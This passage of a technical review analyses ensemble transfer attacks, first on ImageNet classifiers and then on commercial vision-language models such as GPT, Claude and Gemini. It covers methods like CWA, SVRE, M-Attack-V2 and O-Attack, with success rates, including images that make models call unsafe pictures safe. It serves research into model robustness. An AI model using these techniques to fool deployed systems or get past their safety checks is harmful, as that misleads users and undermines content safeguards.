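A much larger test came from Tsinghua University. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries and attacked seven others, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. (The lead author, Chuan Liu, did not work on the 2016 study.) They used 100 of the NIPS 2017 competition images, a budget of 8 and five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. For ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 networks, drawn at random, they ran 40 steps of a strong attack and recorded how often the victims output the target label. The results lay close to a straight line when they plotted success against the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

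success rate = α · log T + C

Each doubling of the ensemble thus adds the same number of percentage points. Chuan Liu and colleagues report that, for a given target label, α depends only on the victim's architecture, while C also varies with the attack settings. They tested only seven victims, which is weak evidence for the claim about α.

Scaling up an ensemble of ordinary networks also improved success against defended victims, by more than 20% on adversarially trained networks, more than 30% on DiffPure (which cleans images with a diffusion model), and more than 70% on the denoiser that won the 2017 competition's defence track. In the 2026 benchmark, nearly every attack from a single ResNet-50 failed against an adversarially trained network. The settings differ, but the contrast suggests that some of the apparent strength of these defences came from testing them with too few surrogates.

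The five target labels make the success rates hard to compare with earlier ones. Cats and cars are common categories, and ImageNet splits cats into several labels, such as tabby and Siamese. Chuan Liu and colleagues do not say whether they counted any of these as "cat". If they did, the task was easier than reaching one randomly chosen label out of a thousand.

### What the logarithmic law can and cannot predict

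The success rate cannot keep rising linearly with log T, because it cannot exceed 100%. If, to use invented numbers, one surrogate gave 10% and 64 gave 60%, each doubling would add 8.3 points and the line would cross 100% at about 1,800 surrogates. The true curve must flatten before that. Chuan Liu and colleagues saw this in their untargeted tests, where they had to reduce the budget to 2 because the success rate otherwise soon reached 100% and stayed there. The straight line probably describes the middle of an S-shaped curve.

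The fit is good within the tested range. The mean squared errors imply typical deviations of 5 to 6 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with 100 images at a success rate near 50%. But with this much noise over six doublings of T, a slight curve could also fit the data. Chuan Liu and colleagues also say that the victim models' loss falls exponentially with T, but they fitted it with straight lines against log T. Such a line means an equal drop with each doubling, which is far slower than an exponential fall.

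They also offer a theorem as motivation. If the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution, the image optimised on T of them approaches the best possible image at a rate of 1/√T, and the excess loss shrinks as 1/T. For cross-entropy they derive a specific size for the excess:

L(x̂) − L(x*) ≈ D / (2T)

where D is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, this is 150,528/128, or 1,176. The losses they measured lay between 0 and 10. The formula would give an excess below 10 only with more than 7,500 surrogates, so it places no constraint on anything in the experiment.

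The derivation has other weak points:

- **Independence.** The 64 surrogates are not independent draws. By the published list, 31 of them come from just five families (RegNet, VGG, EfficientNet, ResNet and ViT), and nearly all learned from the same ImageNet photographs.
- **The budget.** The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image. An attack with a limit per pixel usually pushes many pixels to that limit, where the gradient need not be zero.
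- **The variance of the gradients.** The step from the general result to D/(2T) assumes that the variation in the surrogates' gradients equals the curvature of the loss. If all the surrogates were identical, their gradients would not vary at all, but the loss could still be curved. One surrogate would then be as good as 64, and the excess would be zero.

Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say that the theorems suggest convergence but are not directly related to their measurements. The logarithmic law is therefore an empirical regularity with no derivation.

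### Why plain averaging struggles with many surrogates

Chuan Liu and colleagues found that averaging the surrogates in a momentum attack led to a problem they call gradient conflict. The size of the averaged gradient, measured after ten steps, shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew from 1 to 30 networks. They suggest that ordinary networks' gradients point in nearly random directions and cancel one another.

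The near-orthogonal gradients that Liu and colleagues had measured in 2016 make this easy to quantify. Suppose that all gradients have equal length and that every pair has a cosine of 0.02. The formulas for the average of several gradients then give the following:

| Surrogates | Length of the average gradient, relative to one network's | Cosine with each surrogate's gradient | Cosine with an unseen network's gradient |
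|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

As the ensemble grows, each step becomes less aligned with the surrogates and more aligned with the victim. With one surrogate, the step is fifty times better aligned with the surrogate than with the victim, but with 64 the ratio is less than two. The statistical account predicts this narrowing of the gap between training and test performance. Alignment with the victim, in the last column, levels off because it can't exceed √0.02, or 0.14, however many networks the attacker adds.

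This better alignment comes with slow progress. The momentum attack rescales each gradient, so a shorter gradient does not by itself stop it. But with 64 surrogates, a step makes only about a fifth as much progress on each network as a step of the same size along that network's own gradient. In experiments by Chuan Liu and colleagues, the momentum attack succeeded less often than the alternatives but still improved as the ensemble grew, although they describe complete stagnation.

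Their remedy is the common weakness attack (CWA). It looks for an image near a low point of every surrogate's loss, in places where the loss changes slowly, so that a small mismatch between networks has little effect. In each iteration, the attack takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, starting from where the previous step left the image. It then uses the total movement as the gradient for the main step. Chuan Liu and colleagues combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequency content, which raised targeted success rates on three victims from 36–69% to 58–79%.

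The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) is an older method with a similar aim. It computes the ensemble's gradient once per iteration, then takes several small steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate. Before each step, it corrects that surrogate's gradient by subtracting the difference between the surrogate's and the ensemble's gradients at the start of the iteration. The image can therefore move many times per iteration without following any one network's peculiarities. In Chuan Liu and colleagues' tests, success followed the logarithmic line with SVRE and CWA but not with the plain momentum attack.

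### Using more networks for the same computation

Each additional surrogate requires another gradient computation per step, so researchers usually use about four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* avoids most of this extra computation by changing the surrogates during the attack. At each step, it draws a few networks at random from a larger pool and averages their logits with equal weights. An attack that draws four networks from a pool of 20 at each of ten steps uses about 18 different networks on average, if each step's draw is independent.

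The study compared this selective ensemble with methods that keep the same four surrogates throughout. All the attacks in the next table were untargeted and had a budget of 16. Success is the average over eight victims, which are two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. The momentum and translation columns show the success of each ensemble method when it ran with that technique. The times and memory are for the momentum version, with 1,000 images.

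| Ensemble method | Success with momentum | Success with translation | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, four fixed networks | 72.6% | 79.0% | – | – |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 82.5% | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| AdaEA (adaptive weights) | 73.8% | 78.3% | 88.7 | 19.1 |
| SMER (random order and reweighting) | 80.4% | 81.1% | 92.9 | 21.9 |
| CWA | 73.2% | 65.1% | 9.1 | 20.1 |
| Selective ensemble, four of 20 per step | 88.4% | 90.1% | 5.9 | 14.1 |
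| Equal weights, all 20 networks at every step | 93.2% | 94.5% | – | – |

With the momentum attack, the selective ensemble achieved more than three quarters of the gain in transfer from using 20 networks instead of 4, with a fifth of the computation per step of using all 20. The comparison with other ensemble methods is uneven because the selective ensemble could draw on 20 networks and the others had only four, but it does show that access to more networks helped more than any of the refinements to a fixed set. Combining those refinements with random selection improved transfer further.

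The result for CWA looks very different from the one at Tsinghua, where the method helped considerably. With only four surrogates, there is little cancellation for CWA to correct. The attacks here were also untargeted and ran for ten steps instead of 40, which may suit CWA less.

A smaller experiment varied the total number of networks an attack uses separately from the number it uses at each step. Against four defended victims, attacks using three fixed surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding a fourth network to the pool while still using three per step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step raised it only to 35.2%. Most of the benefit came from adding the fourth network to the pool. This fits the statistical account, in which a learner can process its training examples a few at a time.

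With four networks per step, attack success rose markedly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 networks and more slowly from 20 to 40.

Choosing surrogates at random also improved targeted attacks. With a fixed set of three surrogates from a pool of three Inception-type networks and ResNet-152, attacks produced the target label on four adversarially trained victims 22.1% of the time on average. Drawing three of the four at random at each of 100 steps raised this to 33.1%, and drawing two gave 30.4% in two thirds of the time. But at least two of the victims were adversarially trained versions of architectures in the pool, so these results are weak evidence about targeted transfer to unfamiliar architectures.

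### Which networks to choose

According to Yao and colleagues, some methods try to make the surrogates more diverse, while SVRE and AdaEA, the adaptive ensemble attack by Chen and colleagues, reduce the variance among the surrogates' gradients. These approaches are fairly compatible, because a varied set of networks contains more information about what an unknown victim might do, and a steady gradient at each step makes that information easier to use. SVRE steadies the steps without removing any network from the set.

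The selective-ensemble study tested the effect of surrogate variety by running the untargeted momentum attack with four ResNets, four VGG networks, four DenseNets, four dual-path networks (DPN) or one of each. The published averages favour two of the sets, because VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were victims as well as surrogates. The next table leaves out both and averages the other six victims, which were two transformers and four defended models.

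| Four surrogates | Average success on the six other victims |
|---|---|
| VGG | 55.2% |
| ResNet | 65.6% |
| DPN | 67.4% |
| DenseNet | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 71.9% |

The mixed set did best, but only two points better than the DenseNets. Choosing a poor family made a much larger difference, up to 17 points. Mixing families avoids the worst choice, so it makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know which family suits the victim. The VGG result also suggests that adding networks isn't always the best strategy, because four networks from a weak family may do worse than fewer from a better one.

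Several surrogates can be derived from a single trained network. One approach, LGV, continues the network's training and collects several sets of weights along the way. Another perturbs the internal features of an existing network to produce a large number of "ghost networks". Both take little compute, but the resulting surrogates share an architecture and most of their training. In the terms of the theory, they are strongly dependent, so they should reduce an attack's overfitting to one set of weights more than its overfitting to one architecture.

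### When to depart from equal weights

Weighting surrogates equally is arbitrary and can favour one design, as it did with the ResNets in the 2016 ensemble. Adapting the weights automatically helped little in the comparison above. AdaEA, which weights each surrogate by its contribution to the attack, beat equal weights by 1.2 points with momentum but did 0.7 points worse with translation, and it took 15 times as long as the selective ensemble. Such schemes may gain little because they use no information from the victim, and the surrogates alone provide limited evidence of which ones resemble it.

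Cai and colleagues let the attacker query the victim model. Their attack first optimises an image against N surrogates, each with weight 1/N, and submits it to the victim, which returns its score for each label. If the image fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, raises its weight slightly in one set of weights and lowers it in another, and optimises an image with each set. The attacker submits both images, keeps the weights that gave the lower loss on the victim, and moves on to the next surrogate. The attack needs so few queries because it searches over N weights rather than 150,528 pixel values.

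With 20 surrogates, the method reached the target label more than 90% of the time on victims such as VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, using about three queries per image on average. Cai and colleagues report that this is at most a thirtieth of the queries the best earlier methods needed. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with one or two queries, and 91% of the time on Google Cloud Vision with an average of 2.9 queries.

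These numbers suggest that equal weights are a good starting point. Three queries cover only the equal-weight attempt and a single adjustment to one surrogate, so for many images the successful weights must have been equal or nearly equal. The first attempt probably benefited from the size of the ensemble, since 20 surrogates from a public library are likely to include models related to such common victims. The improvement after the first query may come partly from extra optimisation steps, because the search keeps the best perturbation found so far and the next round appears to continue from it. A control that runs the same number of steps at fixed equal weights would be needed to show how much the reweighting contributes to Cai and colleagues' attack.

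## 2023–2026: attacks on models that describe images

Clarifai's tags did not match ImageNet's labels, so Liu and colleagues had to decide which tags were close enough to the target. Since 2023, commercial chatbots have accepted pictures and answered in sentences, so an attacker on one of these vision-language models has no list of labels or class scores. The goal is still to control what the system reports seeing, with access only to other networks. By September 2026, researchers could do this for most images on several commercial systems and for about half on the hardest ones, but they used a looser definition of success than the matching rate.

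### A target picture in place of a target label

A vision-language model typically contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which writes an answer from those numbers and the user's question. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their encoders, so attackers optimise against public ones, mostly from the CLIP family. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. Each encoder outputs a vector called an embedding. Training makes a picture's embedding similar to its own caption's embedding and dissimilar to other captions' embeddings, so pictures that people would caption alike end up with similar embeddings.

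An attacker with k image encoders, f_1 to f_k, picks a photograph x_t that shows what the victim should report, such as sheep in a field. The attacker then looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

(1/k) · Σ_i cos( f_i(x′), f_i(x_t) )

without exceeding the perturbation budget. In their scaling study, Chuan Liu and colleagues derive this objective from the ordinary targeted attack by replacing the classifiers with encoders and the loss towards a label with the similarity between two embeddings. Any scene can now be the target, and the surrogates and the victim need no labels in common. If the victim's encoder also places x′ near x_t, its language model receives much the same numbers as it would for the sheep, and describes sheep. The optimisation never involves the language model, so an encoder alone can serve as a surrogate.

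An attacker could instead match the embedding of a written caption. AttackVLM, an attack from 2023, found that matching one picture to another works better, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. (The lead author, Xiaohan Zhao, did not work on the 2020 reassessment of targeted transfer.)

The new objective also avoids the uneven weights caused by averaging probabilities in 2016. Each cosine has a weight of 1/k whatever its current value, so an encoder that the image has not yet fooled counts as much as the others.

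Chuan Liu and colleagues first tested adversarial images made using ordinary ImageNet classifiers on three open vision-language models, LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. The attacks succeeded more often with more surrogates, but the three models were harder to fool than image classifiers had been. The researchers took this as support for the view that training on pictures and text together produces more robust representations. Their later success with CLIP surrogates suggests another explanation, that the classifiers were poor stand-ins for the target models' encoders.

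### Scoring a sentence

One of the two main ways researchers score these attacks is the keyword matching rate. People write a few keywords for each target picture, covering the main subject, the action and any prominent setting, and a language model checks how many of them match the victim model's description. The attack succeeds if the share of matches reaches a quarter, a half or all of the keywords, depending on how strict the researchers want to be. With four keywords, one match is enough at the lowest threshold.

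In the other method, the victim describes both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) both require more than 0.5.

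These thresholds differ substantially. Nie and colleagues instruct their judge that a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means two descriptions share a general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they share a subject but differ in perspective or detail. Nie and colleagues also tested two attacks on 19 models at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Success rates fell steadily as the threshold rose, and on many models they approached zero at the strictest settings.

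The judge is also instructed not to lower the score much for extra information unless it contradicts the other description. This matters because some answers combine the original and target pictures. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat towards a picture of sheep, and Claude described sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top. When they altered a picture of a toy fire engine towards geese, another model described a goose in front of a fire-engine play structure. These are partial successes, like the double labels from the image-recognition services.

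These rates are not comparable with matching rates for classifiers, where a match means that the classifier ranks the target label first out of a thousand. A vision-language model can use any words, and a second model judges whether they are close enough. The target pictures also often show common things that a description might mention by accident. Results for AttackVLM give an idea of how often this happens. On 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, the judge accepted only 1% to 4% of its images, but 9% to 11% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable either, because the target pictures, judges and thresholds vary.

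### From Bard to GPT-4o

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble of surrogates to make adversarial images, and Bard described them wrongly 22% of the time. This is closer to an untargeted success rate, since any wrong description counted. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues later tested the same attack, which combines the common weakness method with random frequency changes, on six commercial models from 2026. By their judge's score, the models described the target picture in 10% to 26% of cases.

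Chuan Liu and colleagues used far more surrogates (12 CLIP encoders) and five target objects. They prompted each victim model to describe the image and used a GPT model to check whether the description mentioned the target. The table gives the results for two of their nine victim models.

| Target object | GPT-4o, budget 8 | GPT-4o, budget 16 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 91% |
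| Bird | 56% | 97% | 80% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 42% |

The claim of more than 90% success on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, and the average is 86%. Cars were the hardest target on every victim model at this budget, with success between 42% and 55%, so the choice of object mattered more than the choice of model. The test for a cat is also lenient, because any mention of one counts as success, even if the description still includes the original content.

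Under a stricter rule, an attack succeeded only if a GPT model judged that the description named the target and that the image was not badly corrupted. At a budget of 8, the success rate still exceeded 30% for most target objects. Success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of encoders, as they had with classifiers.

### Models current in 2026

In 2026, Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues improved an earlier attack that matches a random crop of the altered image to a random crop of the target picture at every step. They found that the gradients from two successive crops were almost orthogonal, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop slightly changes the contents of every patch and therefore the whole gradient pattern.

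Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from their mean, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

As with averaging over correlated surrogates, the first term shrinks as K grows, but the second does not disappear. The attack also adds a few pictures similar to the target, so that the adversarial image does not fit the accidental details of one photograph. With these changes, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from about zero to about 0.2.

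The next table shows how often M-Attack-V2 succeeded on six commercial models, using four CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16. The results for Claude come from 100 image pairs and the rest from 1,000.

| Victim | Judge's score above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 60% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 62% | 47% | 18% |
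| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 63% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 89% | 76% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

The attack scored close to the judge's maximum on Grok and Claude, but only about half of those images produced every keyword. On the GPT-6-series models, fewer than one image in five did. Earlier attacks reached at most 36% on these three models by the judge's score, so the improvement is clear by either measure.

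The paper's headline figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% and 61%, are less reliable because they come from 100 pairs and vary between experiments. Under what appear to be the same settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 60% to 69% on Astra and from 58% to 76% on Luna. The commercial interfaces' responses vary somewhat at random, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an 18-point difference. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about three points either way.

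The ranking of models by how easy they are to attack has also changed with new versions. In the same study's tests on older models, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o, 96% to 100% on GPT-5 and 67% on Claude 3.7. By September 2026, Claude was among the easiest to attack and the GPT models were the hardest. Part of the drop in success against GPT may come from a change of judge, since GPT-4o scored the results for the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol scored those for the newer ones.

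These changes to the images are much smaller than those in the Clarifai test. The L2 size Nie and colleagues report for their own attack corresponds to an RMSD of about 11 levels out of 255, compared with 31 for the ensemble images sent to Clarifai. People can still often see the changes. When Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort altered images from clean ones, participants identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8. At a budget of 8, the attack succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on the GPT-6-series models, and at a budget of 4, no more than 20% of the time.

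### Agreement among surrogates

Nie and colleagues started from a different observation. They compared how CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open vision-language models arrange the same pictures, using a similarity measure that does not depend on the size or orientation of the embeddings. Some layers just before the final one were more alike across networks than the final layers were. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore matches the target at several late layers of each surrogate and uses captions as well as pictures. If r is the similarity that one surrogate gives for one random view of the image, the attack in essence maximises

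mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

over all surrogates and views. The second term penalises images that suit some surrogates much better than others. In a targeted attack, disagreement among networks raises the average squared loss, so a penalty on it has some theoretical support. However, Nie and colleagues did not test the attack with the average alone, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

O-Attack, tested on 1,000 image pairs with three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16, had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 under the same scoring. Its rates ranged from 62% on MiMo V2.5 to 86% on Grok. On 14 other widely used models, it averaged 81.7%, with a low of 49% on Seed 2.0. Nie and colleagues call the first ten models "frontier", but they tested only the small Flash-Lite version of Gemini 3.1 and did not include the GPT-6 series.

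O-Attack's images also caused wrong answers to specific questions. On six of the commercial models, accuracy on a set of questions about photographs fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, a loss of about 73% of the correct answers. O-Attack's targeted success rate on the same six models was 81.4% in the main test. M-Attack, an older attack, removed about half of the correct answers and had a targeted success rate of 39.7%. The two tests use different pictures and scoring, so the comparison is rough. Even so, wrong answers were far more common than the attacker's chosen content in 2016, and they no longer are.

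Asking a model to reason for longer did not protect it. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. In tests by Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 sometimes noticed odd patches and zoomed in on them, but its final answer still matched the target image.

When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether pictures contained specified kinds of unsafe content, it detected 76.3% of the unsafe originals and 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attack succeeds if the model calls an unsafe image safe, so the attacker does not need to make the model give any particular description.

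### What the ensemble still contributes

Stronger attacks have narrowed the gap that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 between one surrogate and four. O-Attack's average success rate across the six commercial models was 82.2% with four surrogates and 81.4% with three. Three sets of one or two surrogates gave 74.9%, 70.3% and 60.0%, all higher than the 46.2% that an earlier method, FOA-Attack, achieved with three surrogates.

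Removing surrogates therefore causes a drop of about 7 to 21 points, while adding a fourth gains almost nothing. The fourth was another version of CLIP's B/32 encoder, with the same architecture as one of the first three but different training data. It may have been too similar to that model to help much, so the result does not show that three surrogates are enough.

Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, to their four CLIP encoders. The table shows success on 100 pairs, measured by the judge's score. The last two rows use the five surrogates of a rival method, MPCAttack: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B.

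| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP and two others | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2, three CLIP and two others | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| MPCAttack, three CLIP and two others | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

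The two extra surrogates raised success by 7 to 14 points on the GPT-6-series models. Every victim model improved, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but all six results use the same 100 pairs. The gains are also about as large as the variation between the paper's repeated experiments. When the two surrogates were added to three CLIP encoders instead of four, success on GPT-6.1 Sol rose by almost nothing. The experiments can't show whether the gain came from using more surrogates or different kinds, because none of them added two more CLIP encoders instead.

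Changing the attack made a larger difference than adding surrogates. With the same surrogates, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6-series models. Better optimisation had made a similar difference against image classifiers.

Ensembles do not always make attacks transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that optimising against ensembles did not produce transferable image jailbreaks, which are images meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

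### Victims with a different kind of encoder

A CLIP surrogate should work best against a victim whose encoder resembles CLIP. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues measured transfer between encoders by making 1,000 adversarial images on each of ten encoders and testing them on the others. Images made on one CLIP encoder scored 0.24 to 0.61 on other CLIP encoders but only 0.09 to 0.27 on DINOv2 encoders.

Part of this gap may arise because some encoders give higher similarity scores than others, even to unrelated pictures. The study gives no scores for unaltered pictures to compare with. In the other direction, images made on DINOv2 encoders scored 0.21 to 0.45 on CLIP, which suggests that either CLIP encoders are easier to fool or they give higher scores to any pair of pictures.

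Transfer also depends on the size of the patches into which an encoder divides the image, even within the CLIP family. In a test with only two surrogates at a time, attacks using a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images against Claude 3.7, compared with 6% and 16% for pairs with smaller patches. Against GPT-4o, the pairs with smaller patches did better, at 94% and 96%, compared with 79% for the 32-pixel pair. Attacks using a pair of DINOv2 encoders succeeded on 91% of images against GPT-4o but only 5% against Claude 3.7.

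An attacker who tested one pair of surrogates on GPT-4o would therefore have badly misjudged its effect on Claude. Sets of four surrogates with mixed patch sizes gave more even results, with 59% to 73% on Claude 3.7 and at least 97% on GPT-4o. The main benefit of an ensemble here is that it protects against a poor guess about the victim's encoder, much as mixing families of classifiers avoided the worst choice of surrogate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are closed, so the difference in patch size between their encoders is only an inference.

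Yuan and colleagues tested models with a wider range of known encoders. Their 15 models included six open ones, with encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families, and all their surrogates were CLIP encoders. They argue that the fine detail in a surrogate's gradient is mostly specific to that surrogate, so their attack weakens the gradient's high frequencies at each step. It was the most successful attack on five of the six open models, though this comparison doesn't measure how much success each attack loses when the encoder changes. On the closed models, its largest gain over M-Attack-V2 was 12.3 points, on Claude Opus 4.6, but they ran M-Attack-V2 without its additional target pictures, which probably weakened it.
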